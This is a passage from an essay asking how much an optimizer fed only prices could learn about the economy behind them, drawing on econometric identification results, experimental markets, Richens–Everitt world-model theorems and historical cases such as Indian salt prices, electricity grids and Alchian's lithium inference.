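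In *The identification of preferences from equilibrium prices*, Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (1999) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming different data. In their model, each person starts with a stock of goods, called an endowment, and people trade at prices where total demand equals total supply. An observer sees only the endowments and how prices change with them, not who buys what. Under certain conditions, this is enough to recover every individual's preferences.

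The recovery goes in three steps:

1. Take a sack of grain from the farmer and give it to the smith. The town has as much grain as before, so if prices change, it is because the farmer and the smith spend their wealth differently. Roughly speaking, if meat becomes dearer, the smith spends more of an extra dollar on meat than the farmer does. Enough changes of this kind, along with changes in the totals, show how each person would spend an extra dollar at given prices and income.
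2. These spending patterns determine each person's complete demand. The step relies on a symmetry that holds for anyone who chooses consistently. After compensation for changes in purchasing power, the price of bread affects his demand for meat exactly as much as the price of meat affects his demand for bread.
3. A person's complete demand determines his preferences, meaning which of any two bundles of goods he would rather have.

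The argument requires at least three goods, smooth preferences, and people who spend extra income differently when they are rich than when they are poor. Without the last condition, different preferences can produce the same prices. Chiappori and colleagues give an example with two people and two goods. One person slightly favors the first good and the other favors the second to the same degree, so their preferences cancel in total demand. No price would change if both preferences were a little stronger, so their strength cannot be inferred from prices.

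For a price feed, the most important requirement is that the observer sees the endowments. Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, asked what happens if the observer sees only the total amount of each good and not who owns it. If there are at least as many people as goods, practically any smooth relationship between the totals and prices fits some economy of consistent choosers, at least over a small range, given a suitable rule for dividing up the goods. The data then rule out nothing and identify nobody's preferences. An optimizer with catalogue prices has even less information than this observer, because its feed does not include the totals. The theorem therefore shows that prices can reveal a great deal about what people want when combined with data on who owns what, but not that prices alone can do so, so it matters what else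 is in the feed.

Economists have argued about how realistic the theorem is. Carvajal and Riascos (2008), in *Identification of individual demands from market data under uncertainty*, report that Yves Balasko objected to the extreme smoothness the theorem assumes. Critics objected that Balasko's own version needs prices from situations in which one person owns everything. Carvajal and Riascos avoid both assumptions and extend the recovery of individual demand to economies with financial markets and an uncertain future.

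All these results also assume unlimited data. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, deal with the finite case by elimination. For each observation, they consider every way of dividing the goods that adds up to the total and keeps each person within his budget. They then discard any history of purchases in which someone contradicts himself, for example by choosing one bundle when he could afford another and later doing the reverse. As observations accumulate, fewer histories remain. If a person prefers one bundle to another, a finite number of observations of prices and endowments will prove it.

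Nobody can say in advance how many observations that will take, and after any fixed number some pairs of bundles remain undecided. Kübler and colleagues say their results show where recovery is possible in principle, but don't apply directly to empirical work, partly because real data contain measurement errors.

*May lack of information be the real invisible hand?* (Carvajal and Polemarchakis 2005), a short paper labelled work in progress, shows how much the undecided part can matter. In its model, people buy financial assets before they know which of several possible futures will arrive, and there are too few kinds of asset to insure against all of them. Economists already knew that a planner could usually make everyone in such an economy better off by redistributing the assets. Carvajal and Polemarchakis asked whether a planner with a finite record of prices and endowments could work out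 how to do it.

Carvajal and Polemarchakis proved that some records don't show which reshuffles would raise total welfare. Two different economies fit such a record equally well, and any reshuffle that raises total welfare in one lowers it in the other. If the economy has only two people, a policy that benefits both of them in one version harms both in the other. This can happen because people have so few assets to choose from that their purchases don't show how much they value an extra dollar in one future compared with another. Carvajal and Polemarchakis suggest that if planners can't realistically get the information they would need to improve on a market, inefficiency is not a good reason to criticize it, a conclusion Hayek would probably have liked.

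This offers little reassurance about how much an optimizer could infer about the economy. A planner who wants to help everyone needs to know how each person values money in each possible future, which is about the hardest thing to infer from market data. An optimizer that had inferred which routes carry tin and when a mine closed would have a fair amount of information about the economy without having any about people's preferences.

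### Turbulence in place of quantities

Most price feeds omit quantities and endowments, but changes in price volatility can sometimes make up for the missing data. Rigobon (2003) developed this method in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*. Heteroskedasticity means that the typical size of the shocks to a system varies. For example, mining might have a few years of strikes and floods after a long quiet period.

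Suppose again that we have tin and steel sheet, and that their prices change from day to day only because of changes in the demand for canned food and in the output of tin mines. Let d be the part of a day's change in the price of tin that comes from demand, and s the part that comes from the mines, so tin's price changes by d + s. Demand moves the price of steel sheet half as much as it moves tin's, in the same direction. The mines also move it half as much, but in the opposite direction, so the price of steel sheet changes by 0.5d − 0.5s. An observer sees only the two prices and doesn't know that either fraction is one half.

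The observer can calculate three numbers from the daily changes. Two are variances, the average squared change in each price. The third is the covariance, the average product of the two changes, which is positive if the prices tend to move together and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose that d and s are independent and average zero, and that each has a variance of 4 in calm years. In the turbulent years the variance of s rises to 16, and nothing else changes.

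| | Calm years | Turbulent years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of tin | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Variance of steel sheet | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Covariance | 0 | −6 | −6 |

In the calm years, the prices of tin and steel sheet seem unrelated because the effects of the two kinds of event on their covariance cancel out. An observer with data from only these years could just as well suppose that one kind of event affects only tin and another affects only steel. More data from calm years would not help, because it would still provide only three numbers for finding four unknowns (the two responses of steel and the two variances).

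The turbulent years provide the missing information because they differ from the other period only in their extra mining events, which added 12 to the variance of tin and −6 to the covariance. So when the mines move tin by $1, steel sheet moves by −6/12, or 50 cents in the opposite direction. The observer can cancel the mines' effect by adding half of tin's change to steel's change each day, which leaves only the effect of demand. Comparing that remainder with the price of tin shows that when demand moves tin by $1, steel moves 50 cents in the same direction.

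This works on individual days too. When tin rises by $6, the cause was demand if steel sheet rises by $3, and the mines if steel sheet falls by $3. The observer could not tell these two events apart from the three towns' tin prices alone, but can do so by adding the price of steel sheet, without knowing any quantities.

The example assumes that only mining became more turbulent, but Rigobon's method allows both variances to change. With two periods, there are then six unknowns (two responses and four variances) and six numbers to work from, which Rigobon showed is just enough to solve for the unknowns. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Rigobon used the method to measure how far trouble in Argentina's government bonds spread to Mexico's, and the reverse. This is hard to measure from ordinary correlations because each market affects the other.

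The method depends on several assumptions, and each can fail for real prices:

- The responses have to stay the same in both periods. If canners switch to glass jars when tin becomes unreliable, the price of steel sheet no longer responds to the mines as it did before.
- The kinds of event have to be independent. If news of a strike makes canners stockpile tin, then demand and supply shift together. Rigobon discusses extensions for shocks that affect everything at once.
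- In the basic version, there can be no more kinds of event than prices. A third kind, such as a fire at a steel mill, would already be too many for two prices. A panel with thousands of prices has more room, but the economy behind it also has many more kinds of event.
- The variances must not all change in the same proportion. If both kinds of event had become four times as variable, the three numbers would be 32, 8 and 0, and the observer would be no better off.

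The last problem also arises in milder forms. *Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity* (Lewis, 2018) finds that standard statistical methods become unreliable when variances barely change or change almost in proportion, and develops tests to detect this. *Partially identified heteroskedastic SVARs* (Bacchiocchi, Bastianin and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some of the changes in variance can't be told apart, an analyst can still get a unique answer by adding outside assumptions, such as that one kind of event has no immediate effect on one of the prices. *Blended Identification in Structural VARs* (Carriero, Marcellino and Tornese) combines changes in variance with other clues, including the direction in which an event should move a price and accounts of historical episodes. Knowing a little economics or history can therefore help an analyst learn more from the same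 prices.

Even when the method works, it only sorts events into kinds. Lewis (2018), in *Identifying Shocks via Time-Varying Volatility*, describes the result as identification up to the order of the shocks, which means that we can't tell from the numbers alone which kind is mining and which is demand. Lütkepohl likewise notes that matching statistical shocks to economic ones takes a further step. For tin and steel sheet, a person would take that step by reasoning that a flooded mine should make canners buy less steel.

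Under Rigobon's method, how much an optimizer can learn about the causes depends on which years its data cover as well as how many. Ten more years of quiet prices would make the three numbers more precise without helping to separate the causes, whereas a single year of strikes might be enough to separate them. A long price history is more likely to include such a year, but it is also more likely to include a change in how cans are made, after which the old responses no longer hold.

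## Whether a cost minimizer gains from knowing why prices move

An optimizer could learn a lot about an economy from prices across many places and years, but it has little reason to unless this makes its designs cheaper. According to the ignorance argument it doesn't, because once the optimizer knows a price, knowing its cause adds no information about costs. This was true in the example of the copper and aluminium cables, where the firm paid the price the optimizer was given and received all the metal it ordered. In real purchases, one of these conditions often fails.

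### Buying a year after designing

Suppose engineers have to commit to a design today, but the factory buys the metal next year. As before, the copper cable costs 2.1 times the price of a kilogram of copper, and the aluminium cable costs $18, assuming aluminium's price doesn't change. Copper costs $8 a kilogram today. Next year it will cost $8 if a closed mine reopens and $14 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely.

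An optimizer that uses only today's prices picks copper, at $16.80 per cable, over aluminium, at $18. Half the time the factory then pays $29.40 per cable, so copper's average cost is $23.10. An optimizer given only the odds picks aluminium because $18 is below that average. One that is told whether the mine will reopen picks copper if it will and aluminium if it won't.

| What the optimizer knows | Its choice | Expected cost |
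|---|---|---|
| Today's price | Copper | $23.10 |
| The odds of each price next year | Aluminium | $18.00 |
| Whether the mine will reopen | Copper or aluminium | $17.40 |

Knowing the odds saves $5.10, and knowing the mine's fate saves another 60 cents. An optimizer could estimate the odds without knowing anything about mines, by checking old price lists for how often copper at $8 has risen to $14 within a year. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from price statistics rather than from knowing the cause.

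How much of the saving comes from knowing the odds, and how much from knowing what will happen to the mine, depends on the numbers, though. If the aluminium cable's fittings cost $20 instead of $15, the cable costs $23. Knowing the odds then saves only 10 cents, and knowing what will happen to the mine saves a further $3.10. News about a cause tends to be worth most when the odds make the expected costs of two designs nearly equal. With the $18 aluminium cable, the expected costs are equal when the chance of $14 copper is 2 in 21, about 9.5 percent. News about the mine would then be worth about $1.09 per cable, the most it can be worth at any odds.

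The influence diagram shows why the price no longer screens off its cause. Let M be whether the mine reopens, P₀ today's price and P₁ next year's price, with D and U the design and the utility as before. The arrows are:

M → P₁, P₁ → U, P₀ → D, D → U

The optimizer now observes one price, but its cost depends on a later one, P₁. By the test of Everitt and colleagues, M can now have value of information, because nobody knows P₁ yet and the path M → P₁ → U stays open. Anything else that helps predict P₁, such as last year's prices or the amount of copper in warehouses, can also have value of information under this test.

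Whether this knowledge helps an optimizer in training depends on how its developers score it. If they score every design at today's catalogue price, the copper cable scores $16.80 whatever happens to the mine, and both gains disappear. The factory still loses money when copper rises, but the loss doesn't affect the optimizer's score. Developers who want an ignorant optimizer could score it this way, but its designs would be worse whenever prices move between design and purchase.

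They might avoid much of that cost by adding a forecast to the feed. The cost of a finished design is quantities times prices, so its expected cost depends only on the average price the buyer can expect for each input. If a forecaster who knows about the mine supplies that average ($8 or $14, depending on the news), the optimizer gets the full saving and gains nothing from the forecaster's reasons. Someone still has to make the forecast, but with a good one the optimizer doesn't need to know the causes, just as it doesn't need to know what is behind a current price for a purchase made today.

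### Missing futures markets

Sometimes a market supplies the number. A futures contract sets a price today for goods that the seller will deliver later. If the factory has to buy next year's copper through such a contract, the optimizer once more sees the price that the factory will pay, and the cause has no further value. (If the factory may also wait and buy at next year's price, news that the market hasn't yet absorbed is still worth something.)

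The economist Kenneth Arrow returned several times to what happens when markets for future delivery don't exist. In a Vienna lecture, *Knowledge, Belief and the Economic System* (Arrow, 2013), he restated Hayek's claim and asked why, if it is right, anyone bothers to form beliefs about the economy. He answered that many markets are missing. Someone building a steel plant would like to sell steel now for delivery in five years, but can't. Nobody could even write such a contract for cars, because neither the maker nor the buyer knows what a car will be like by then. Minerals and crops change less ("copper is copper"), so they do have futures markets, though not for very distant dates.

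An optimizer could therefore often rely on a futures price when choosing a metal for a cable, but usually not when choosing connectors, chips or motors. A typical product contains more manufactured parts than raw metal.

Arrow (1986) argued in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System* that without these markets, each decision-maker needs a model that predicts future prices. He called this "an informational burden of an entirely different magnitude" from optimizing at known prices, and thought it contradicted the economy of information that people praise in the price system. This is a serious objection to the second step of the ignorance argument, because it shows that a buyer who commits early needs forecasts. But a forecast need not come from a causal model. In the first version of the cable example, knowing the odds was enough to get most of the saving.

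Arrow had listed some of the information useful for such forecasts in an earlier lecture, *Information and Economic Behavior* (Arrow, 1973). Past prices help to predict future ones, so they affect present choices, even though economics students learn that bygones are bygones and that past prices should not matter. Sales figures help too, because a price is less likely to rise after sales have been falling. Arrow remarked that it is easy to prove that one can always do better by using a signal that is statistically related to what one cares about. This is slightly too strong, since a signal helps only if it sometimes changes the decision. News that raised the mine's chance of reopening from 50 to 60 percent would not help the cable's designer, who would choose aluminium either way.

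Arrow also pointed out that a piece of information costs the same however often its owner uses it, so large producers have reason to acquire better information than small ones. Hayek's tin user has two reasons to ignore the mines. He can usually decide well enough from the price alone, and finding out more would cost him more than it saved. The second reason holds only because he operates on a small scale. A saving of sixty cents on one cable would not pay for a phone call to a mining analyst, but it adds up to $6 million for an optimizer whose designs go into ten million cables.

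### Shortages that do not show in the price

A buyer can also gain from knowing about a shortage on the day of purchase, if the price is rigid and doesn't rise. If sellers keep copper at $8 during a shortage and ration it, a buyer most needs to know whether he will get any. Arrow partly agreed with the Hungarian economist János Kornai that economic theory exaggerates the role of prices, compared with quantities, in guiding firms.

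Suppose a copper supplier quotes $8 but has a 10 percent chance of failing to deliver, and a failure delays the product at a cost of $30 per cable. The copper cable's expected cost is then $16.80 + $3 = $19.80. An optimizer given only the price would choose copper. Given the failure rate as well, it would choose aluminium at $18 and save $1.80 per cable on average. With advance information about whether each delivery would arrive, it would use copper nine times in ten and aluminium otherwise, at an average cost of $16.92.

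In the diagram, the cause of the shortage now also affects the utility through delivery, and knowing the price does not block that path. A longer price history may not help either, because a rigid price can stay at $8 in both good and bad years. The optimizer would need delivery records.

Firms often deal with this risk by finding a second supplier, which makes the structure of the economy matter. Suppose another supplier also quotes $8 and also fails 10 percent of the time, and the factory can turn to it whenever the first one fails. If the two fail independently, both fail only 1 percent of the time, and the copper cable's expected cost falls to $17.10, which is cheaper than aluminium. If both get their copper from the same smelter and always fail together, the expected cost is still $19.80. So the cheapest design depends on who supplies the suppliers, which the factory can't learn from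 two identical quotes of $8.

This seems to be the clearest case in which a cost minimizer gains from knowing about the economy behind its prices. Even here, it could learn what it needs from records of whether the two suppliers tend to fail in the same weeks. It could learn from those records that something links the suppliers without knowing that the link is a smelter.

### Traders who worked out what others knew

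These calculations show when an inference would be useful, and economists have also tested whether people make such inferences when they are useful. Smith's markets couldn't test this, because each buyer already knew what the good was worth to him and had nothing to learn about its value from the price. A firm buying copper to use today is in a similar position, but a firm choosing a design for next year is more like a buyer of shares, whose value depends on facts that other people may already know.

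In *Efficiency of Experimental Security Markets with Insider Information* (1982), Plott and Sunder created a market in a security of this kind, with a payoff that depended on a randomly drawn state. Some traders, the insiders, knew the state before trading began, and the others did not know who the insiders were. After traders had repeated the exercise, prices moved almost immediately to about the level that theory predicts when everyone knows the state. The insiders made almost the same profits as everyone else.

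This result supports Hayek's premise but undermines the conclusion that others might draw from it. Insiders earned almost nothing extra from their knowledge because the price let everyone else catch up. They did so by working out the state, as Banks describes in *Price-conveyed Information versus Observed Insider Behavior*. Banks also asked whether they learned it from the price itself or from watching how the insiders traded. This matters for an optimizer, which would see the prices in its feed but not the traders.

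Plott and Sunder then made the task harder by giving no trader full information about the state. *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1983), which appeared in a journal in 1988, reports eleven markets with eight or twelve traders each. The state was x, y or z. If it was x, half the traders learned that it was not y and the other half that it was not z, so together they had enough information to identify it. Nobody knew what the security paid anyone else.

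In the first market, when the state was x, a certificate paid 230 francs (the laboratory's currency) to one type of trader and 70 to the other. The second type earned 300 in state z, so a trader of that type who knew only that the state was not y would expect a certificate to pay about 199. The price should therefore settle near 199 if each trader relied only on his own clue, but reach 230 if the market combined the clues. In that case, the first type should also end up with all the certificates.

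Markets like this one, with a single security that paid different traders different amounts, combined very little of the information. Prices came close to the full-information level when the security paid everyone the same, and also when traders had a separate security for each of the three states, even though payoffs still varied between traders. Plott and Sunder suspected that traders need to be able to tell why others are bidding. With one security and mixed payoffs, a high bid might come from someone with good news or from someone who simply earns more in that state, but three prices made it possible to tell these explanations apart. Someone who sees only the price of tin has a similar problem telling a rise in demand from a loss of supply.

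Later experiments make the result look less secure. Forsythe and Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, found evidence that markets combine scattered information, but in a design chosen to give the theory its best chance. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, failed to replicate Plott and Sunder's result. They concluded that under the original conditions, the theory is very unlikely to describe prices better than the assumption that traders rely on their own information. They got robust results by combining features of the original markets in a new way, but they describe the effect as fragile.

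People can therefore learn a hidden fact from prices when they can profit from it, most reliably when somebody in the market already knows it. But Plott and Sunder's traders only had to work out which of three known states had occurred, and they knew how likely each was and what a certificate would pay them in each. An optimizer with only a price feed would have to discover that there were states at all.

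### What it takes to do well when conditions change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, AI researchers Richens and Everitt (2024) proved more generally that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however its developers trained it. By this they mean that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

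The proof is a way of questioning the agent, and the cable can illustrate it. Suppose we want to know r, the chance that copper will cost $14 next year, and we have an optimizer that always makes the best choice. We tell it that the market will run its usual course with probability q, and that otherwise a government will hold copper at $8. The chance of $14 copper is now q × r, and the optimizer picks aluminium if that exceeds the break-even chance of 2/21. We start with q at zero and raise it until the optimizer switches from copper to aluminium. If it switches when q is 4/21, then:

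r = (2/21) ÷ (4/21) = 1/2

We then repeat the questions for a world where the mine has to stay closed and for one where it has to open. If the answers for r differ between the two, the mine affects the price. With enough such questions, we could draw every arrow that leads to the optimizer's costs and attach the right probabilities. If the optimizer makes small mistakes, the errors in the reconstruction are roughly proportional to them, and we may miss some weak causal links.

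The theorem has two main assumptions. One is that the task is "unmediated", which means that the agent's decision doesn't influence anything in the environment that in turn affects its payoff. A price-taker satisfies this assumption by definition. (Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without it, which would bring in optimizers large enough to move prices.)

The other assumption, "domain dependence", is that no single policy is best in every possible environment. This assumption fails for an optimizer that sees the price it will pay. Its best rule is to choose copper when copper costs less than $8.57 and aluminium when it costs more, whether copper usually costs $5 or $12 and whether miners strike every year or never. Richens and Everitt prove a general lemma that if an agent observes everything its payoff depends on, one policy is best for every distribution. The theorem therefore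 does not show that such an optimizer needs to learn anything about the copper industry, which is consistent with Hayek's argument.

If the factory buys later, the best choice depends on whether the chance of $14 copper is above or below 2/21. Whether it is above or below varies between environments, so the assumption holds again and the theorem applies. A missing price has much the same effect as a late one, since the optimizer has to guess it. Richens and Everitt include hiding some of the agent's inputs among the changes the agent must handle.

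However, the theorem requires the agent to do well after any "local intervention" on any variable in the environment, and under every combination of these interventions with every set of probabilities. A local intervention is a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the others, such as shutting a mine or adding $2 to a price. Richens and Everitt simplify the task by letting the agent know which change has occurred. A price feed reflects only the changes that happened to occur, and doesn't identify them.

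An optimizer trained on such a feed might do badly when conditions change, and the theorem doesn't apply to agents that do badly. Richens and Everitt warn that needing a causal model doesn't ensure that an agent will acquire one. If its training data can't identify the model, the agent can't learn it and won't adapt well. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some but not all of the causal knowledge, though their theorems don't establish how much.

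In rare cases, even a perfect agent's choices would not show whether it knew about a factor that affects prices. For example, a factor that made copper's price more erratic without changing its average would not change the expected cost of either cable, so knowing about it would not affect the choice between them.

### Agents that pursue goals in several steps

A later theorem concerns agents that can reach many different goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if such an agent is good enough at goals with several steps, its choices reveal how likely each of its actions is to lead to each outcome. Their method has the agent commit, with its first action, to one of two goals, either seeing some outcome at most k times in a set number of tries or seeing it more than k times. The value of k at which the agent's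 choice switches shows roughly how likely the outcome is.

If P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate can fall short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best, then the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with probability one half and a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, the bound is 0.10. The bound shrinks as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The researchers also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

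The 2025 theorem doesn't cover a one-shot design tool, which picks a design and receives a cost, with no later steps to plan. Richens and colleagues proved separately that if an agent's goals all have to come true immediately after its first action, we can't infer useful bounds on its environment's probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent doesn't need a world model. The 2024 theorem could still apply to a one-shot tool that designs now for a purchase next year, because it concerns changes in the environment rather than chains of goals. The 2025 theorem is more relevant to a purchasing agent that orders parts, waits for deliveries and changes suppliers.

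*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. It also shows that goals offering a choice between only two sequences are enough to recover the model. The extension could undermine the ignorance argument, because an agent with a price feed sees only part of the economy. But the goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't see. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

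A cost target is a goal of the second kind. An agent that must keep its copper spending within a budget for five years will see every price it pays, and it can meet the target without representing the mines that supply the copper. It may still have to predict prices, and how much it learns about the economy then depends on what good predictions require.

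## What researchers have recovered from price data

An optimizer that has to predict prices can learn only as much about an economy as its data contain. Researchers have used real and simulated prices to draw conclusions about railroads, power lines and a secret weapon. They also relied on maps, yearbooks and knowledge of how the prices came about, which an optimizer with only price data would lack.

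### Salt and railroads

In northern India under British rule, people bought several kinds of salt, each from only one place. Kohat salt, a pinkish rock salt, came from a mine at Kohat, and powdery Sambhar salt came from the Sambhar Salt Lake. Official statistics listed a separate price for each. If they listed a price for Kohat salt in a distant district, merchants must have carried it there from Kohat. These records are a real-world version of the example with three towns and one tin mine.

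Donaldson (2018), in *Railroads of the Raj*, used them to measure how much railroads lowered trade costs. Nobody can observe a trade cost in full, because freight charges leave out delays and the risk of loss. But price gaps can reveal it when a good has only one source, as they did for the tin. Donaldson treats that cost as a multiple of the price, so his equation uses logarithms:

ln(price at destination) − ln(price at source) = ln(trade cost)

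For example, if salt costs 4 rupees at the mine and 5 rupees in a distant market, the trade cost is 5/4, or 1.25, meaning carrying the salt adds 25 percent to its price.

The data cover six kinds of salt in 133 districts from 1861 to 1930, with 7,345 observations. Donaldson didn't have prices at the points where salt left its sources, so he estimated a base price for each kind of salt in each year. He also allowed for permanent factors, such as distance or differences of language and caste, that made a kind of salt more expensive in a particular district. He then had to explain only how prices changed in some districts relative to others, for example when a railroad reached one district but not its neighbor.

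To connect these changes with the railroads, Donaldson used a map of roads, rivers, coasts and railroads, with an opening year for each stretch of track about 20 kilometers long. A computer can find the cheapest route from each salt source to each district in each year, given a guess at how much a kilometer by road, river or sea cost relative to one by rail. Donaldson tried values from 1 to 10 for each of these relative costs and kept the combination that fitted the salt prices best. He could then compare the result with historical freight rates.

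| Cost per kilometer, relative to rail | Estimate from salt prices | 95 percent interval | Historical freight rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2.375 | 1.75 to 10 | 4.5 |
| River | 2.25 | 1.5 to 6.25 | 3.0 |
| Coast | 6.188 | 5.875 to 10 | 2.25 |

The salt prices alone showed that every other kind of transport cost more per kilometer than rail, but they were much less informative about how much more. The interval for roads runs from less than half the historical rate to more than twice it. Two of the intervals end at 10, the highest value Donaldson tried, so those two may be wider still. The calculation accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in salt prices whether it used his estimates or the historical freight rates, though much of that probably comes from the allowances for each salt, year and district.

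The estimate for coastal shipping is nearly three times the freight rate, and its interval excludes that rate. Donaldson concludes that the cost of coastal trade rose more steeply with distance than freight charges did. This is plausible, since he was trying to measure costs that freight charges omit, but an error in the map or the model could also produce the gap.

Donaldson also estimated that if a new railroad halved the effective distance between a salt source and a district, the price of that salt in the district fell by about 11 percent relative to its price at the source. The 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 19 percent. Effective distance is the length of the cheapest route, converted into kilometers of rail.

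So he recovered the relative costs of different kinds of transport, but he already had the transport network and the origin of each salt on his map. He also had to assume that price gaps equal trade costs, an assumption he notes cannot be tested without separate data on those costs. He could not isolate the effect of the trains themselves, because telegraph lines ran along the tracks and the post traveled free by rail. The railroads therefore also spread news about prices, and his estimates combine these effects.

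An optimizer with the same prices but no map could still detect that price gaps between certain districts narrowed in certain years. Inferring that those districts lay along a new railway line would be harder, and Donaldson had no reason to try it.

### Markets with different languages

Not all trade costs are transport costs. Fenske and Kala (2021), in *Linguistic Distance and Market Integration in India*, asked whether prices moved together less closely in places where people spoke different languages. They used prices from 1861 to 1921 in more than 200 markets in what are now India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Burma. For each pair of markets, they calculated the correlation between the two price series, which is 1 if the prices always rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated. They compared these correlations with how far apart the local languages are on the language family tree,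 after allowing for physical distance, religion, climate and many other differences.

Fenske and Kala estimate that the correlation between two markets' prices was lower if their languages were unrelated than if they shared a language, by 0.067 for wheat, 0.035 for rice and 0.189 for salt. The average correlation was 0.81 for wheat and rice and 0.54 for salt. Their data combine the kinds of salt that Donaldson separated, so part of the salt result might come from different language areas buying from different mines.

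Fenske and Kala found that markets with similar languages had also been on the railroad network for longer, had more similar literacy rates and had populations that were genetically closer, but none of these factors fully explained the connection.

The researchers took the languages from the 1901 census, and nobody could have worked out the languages of a particular pair of markets from the prices. If the wheat prices in two towns have a correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.81, the towns may have different languages, but there may also be a mountain range between them. The effect of language can be detected only across thousands of pairs, and only by someone who already has the language data. An optimizer trained on these prices could benefit from learning that prices in some groups of markets move together, but it could not tell that some of the boundaries between groups were linguistic.

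### Electricity prices and the grid

Electricity offers a more direct test, because its prices can reflect the network in detail. Wholesale markets in the United States set a separate price at each node, a point where power enters or leaves the grid. The grid operator collects offers from power plants, then solves an optimization problem to find the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. The price at a node is the extra cost of delivering one more megawatt-hour there. Apart from small differences caused by power lost in transmission, prices differ between nodes only when a line is full.

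These differences depend on the whole network because electricity spreads over every available path. Suppose identical lines connect three nodes, A, B and C, in a triangle. The plant at A produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour, the plant at B produces it for $50, and customers at C need 120 megawatts. Two thirds of the power from A to C takes the direct line, and the other third goes through B because that path is twice as long. Similarly, a third of the power from B to C goes through A.

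If every line has enough room, A's plant supplies everyone and the price is $20 at all three nodes. But if the line from A to C can carry only 60 megawatts, the cheapest solution is for each plant to produce 60 megawatts, which puts 40 megawatts from A and 20 from B on that line. To deliver one more megawatt to C without overloading the line, the operator has to turn A's plant down by one megawatt and B's up by two. The extra cost is 2 × 50 − 20 = $80, so the price at C is higher than the cost of power from either plant.

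| | Price at A | Price at B | Price at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line is full | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The line A–C is full | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| The line A–C is full and there is no line A–B | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Without the line between A and B, each plant would still produce 60 megawatts, but B's plant could meet any extra demand at C by itself, and the price at C would be $50. The line carries no net power in this example, because flows of 20 megawatts in each direction cancel out, but it still changes the price at C by $30.

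In *Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking*, Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2014) investigated whether they could work out from prices which nodes of a power grid are connected. They simulated a standard test grid with 30 nodes and 41 lines, and computed its prices from real records of electricity use. The simulation covered one day in 288 five-minute intervals. They dropped 3 intervals in which demand could not be met and 45 in which no line was full, which left 240 sets of prices.

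Only three lines were ever full that day, but Kekatos and colleagues still estimated connections across the whole grid. They concluded that publishing prices risks exposing a network's structure. They compared the estimated network with the true one in a picture but didn't count how many of the 41 lines they got right, so their accuracy is hard to judge.

The researchers also already knew how the prices had been calculated and that grids have few lines compared with the number of possible connections. They assumed that they knew the average number of connections per node, about 2.7, and used it to choose their method's settings. This assumption mattered a great deal because, depending on the settings, the method produced networks with 0.4 to 6.5 connections per node from the same 240 sets of prices.

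In a second test, they simulated a month of prices and replaced two lines with two others halfway through. Their method detected one replacement promptly, but it showed the other new line in use at the start of the month, before that line existed.

The researchers recovered unlabelled structure, a pattern found in numbers without knowing which real places, firms or events it stands for. The result might show that column 2 connects to column 6, but not which towns those columns represent. The researchers could recover only the relative strengths of the connections, because multiplying every strength by the same number and adjusting the congestion charges to match would have left the prices unchanged.

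The task is easier with simulated prices because they come from exactly the model that the researchers use to interpret them. Birge, Hortacsu and Pavlin (2017), in *Inverse Optimization for the Recovery of Market Structure from Market Outcomes*, used real data from the Midcontinent ISO, which operates an electricity market in the central United States. They recovered transmission limits that explain why prices vary but that the operator does not disclose to buyers and sellers. Prices calculated from the recovered limits correlated highly with the real prices under a wide variety of market conditions. They also used their reconstruction to study which plants might be able to raise local prices.

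This is probably the strongest evidence that real prices can reveal hidden parts of an economy. It rests on the assumption that the data contain no noise, though, and a high correlation with real prices doesn't prove that every recovered limit is correct. Koopmans's prankster had a false demand equation that fitted every observation. But an optimizer that only had to predict prices wouldn't need to resolve such ambiguities, since two structures that always lead to the same prices would give equally good predictions.

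*Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* (Liang and Dvorkin, 2023) uses market results to estimate the prices at which individual power plants offer to sell electricity. It tests the method in simulations, including one based on New York's grid with 1,814 nodes. A plant's offer affects the price at a node only when that plant would supply the next megawatt there, so researchers can't recover every offer from a single hour's prices. They can recover more offers from many hours of data, because different plants set the price at different times.

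This comes close to the private information in Smith's experiments, where each seller's cost was on a card that nobody else saw. Liang and Dvorkin note that plants usually offer power at or slightly above their production costs, so anyone who recovers the offers has a good idea of the costs. But their approach uses production schedules as well as prices, and operators also publish most of the details of how these markets work. An optimizer that received only the prices would have a harder problem.

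### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

In the best-known inference from prices, the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the essential metal in the new hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s he worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US military. The metal was a military secret, and RAND's physicists and engineers wouldn't tell the economists what it was. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) recounts how Alchian found out. He looked up producers of the likely metals (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) in a government yearbook, then asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Only shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply.

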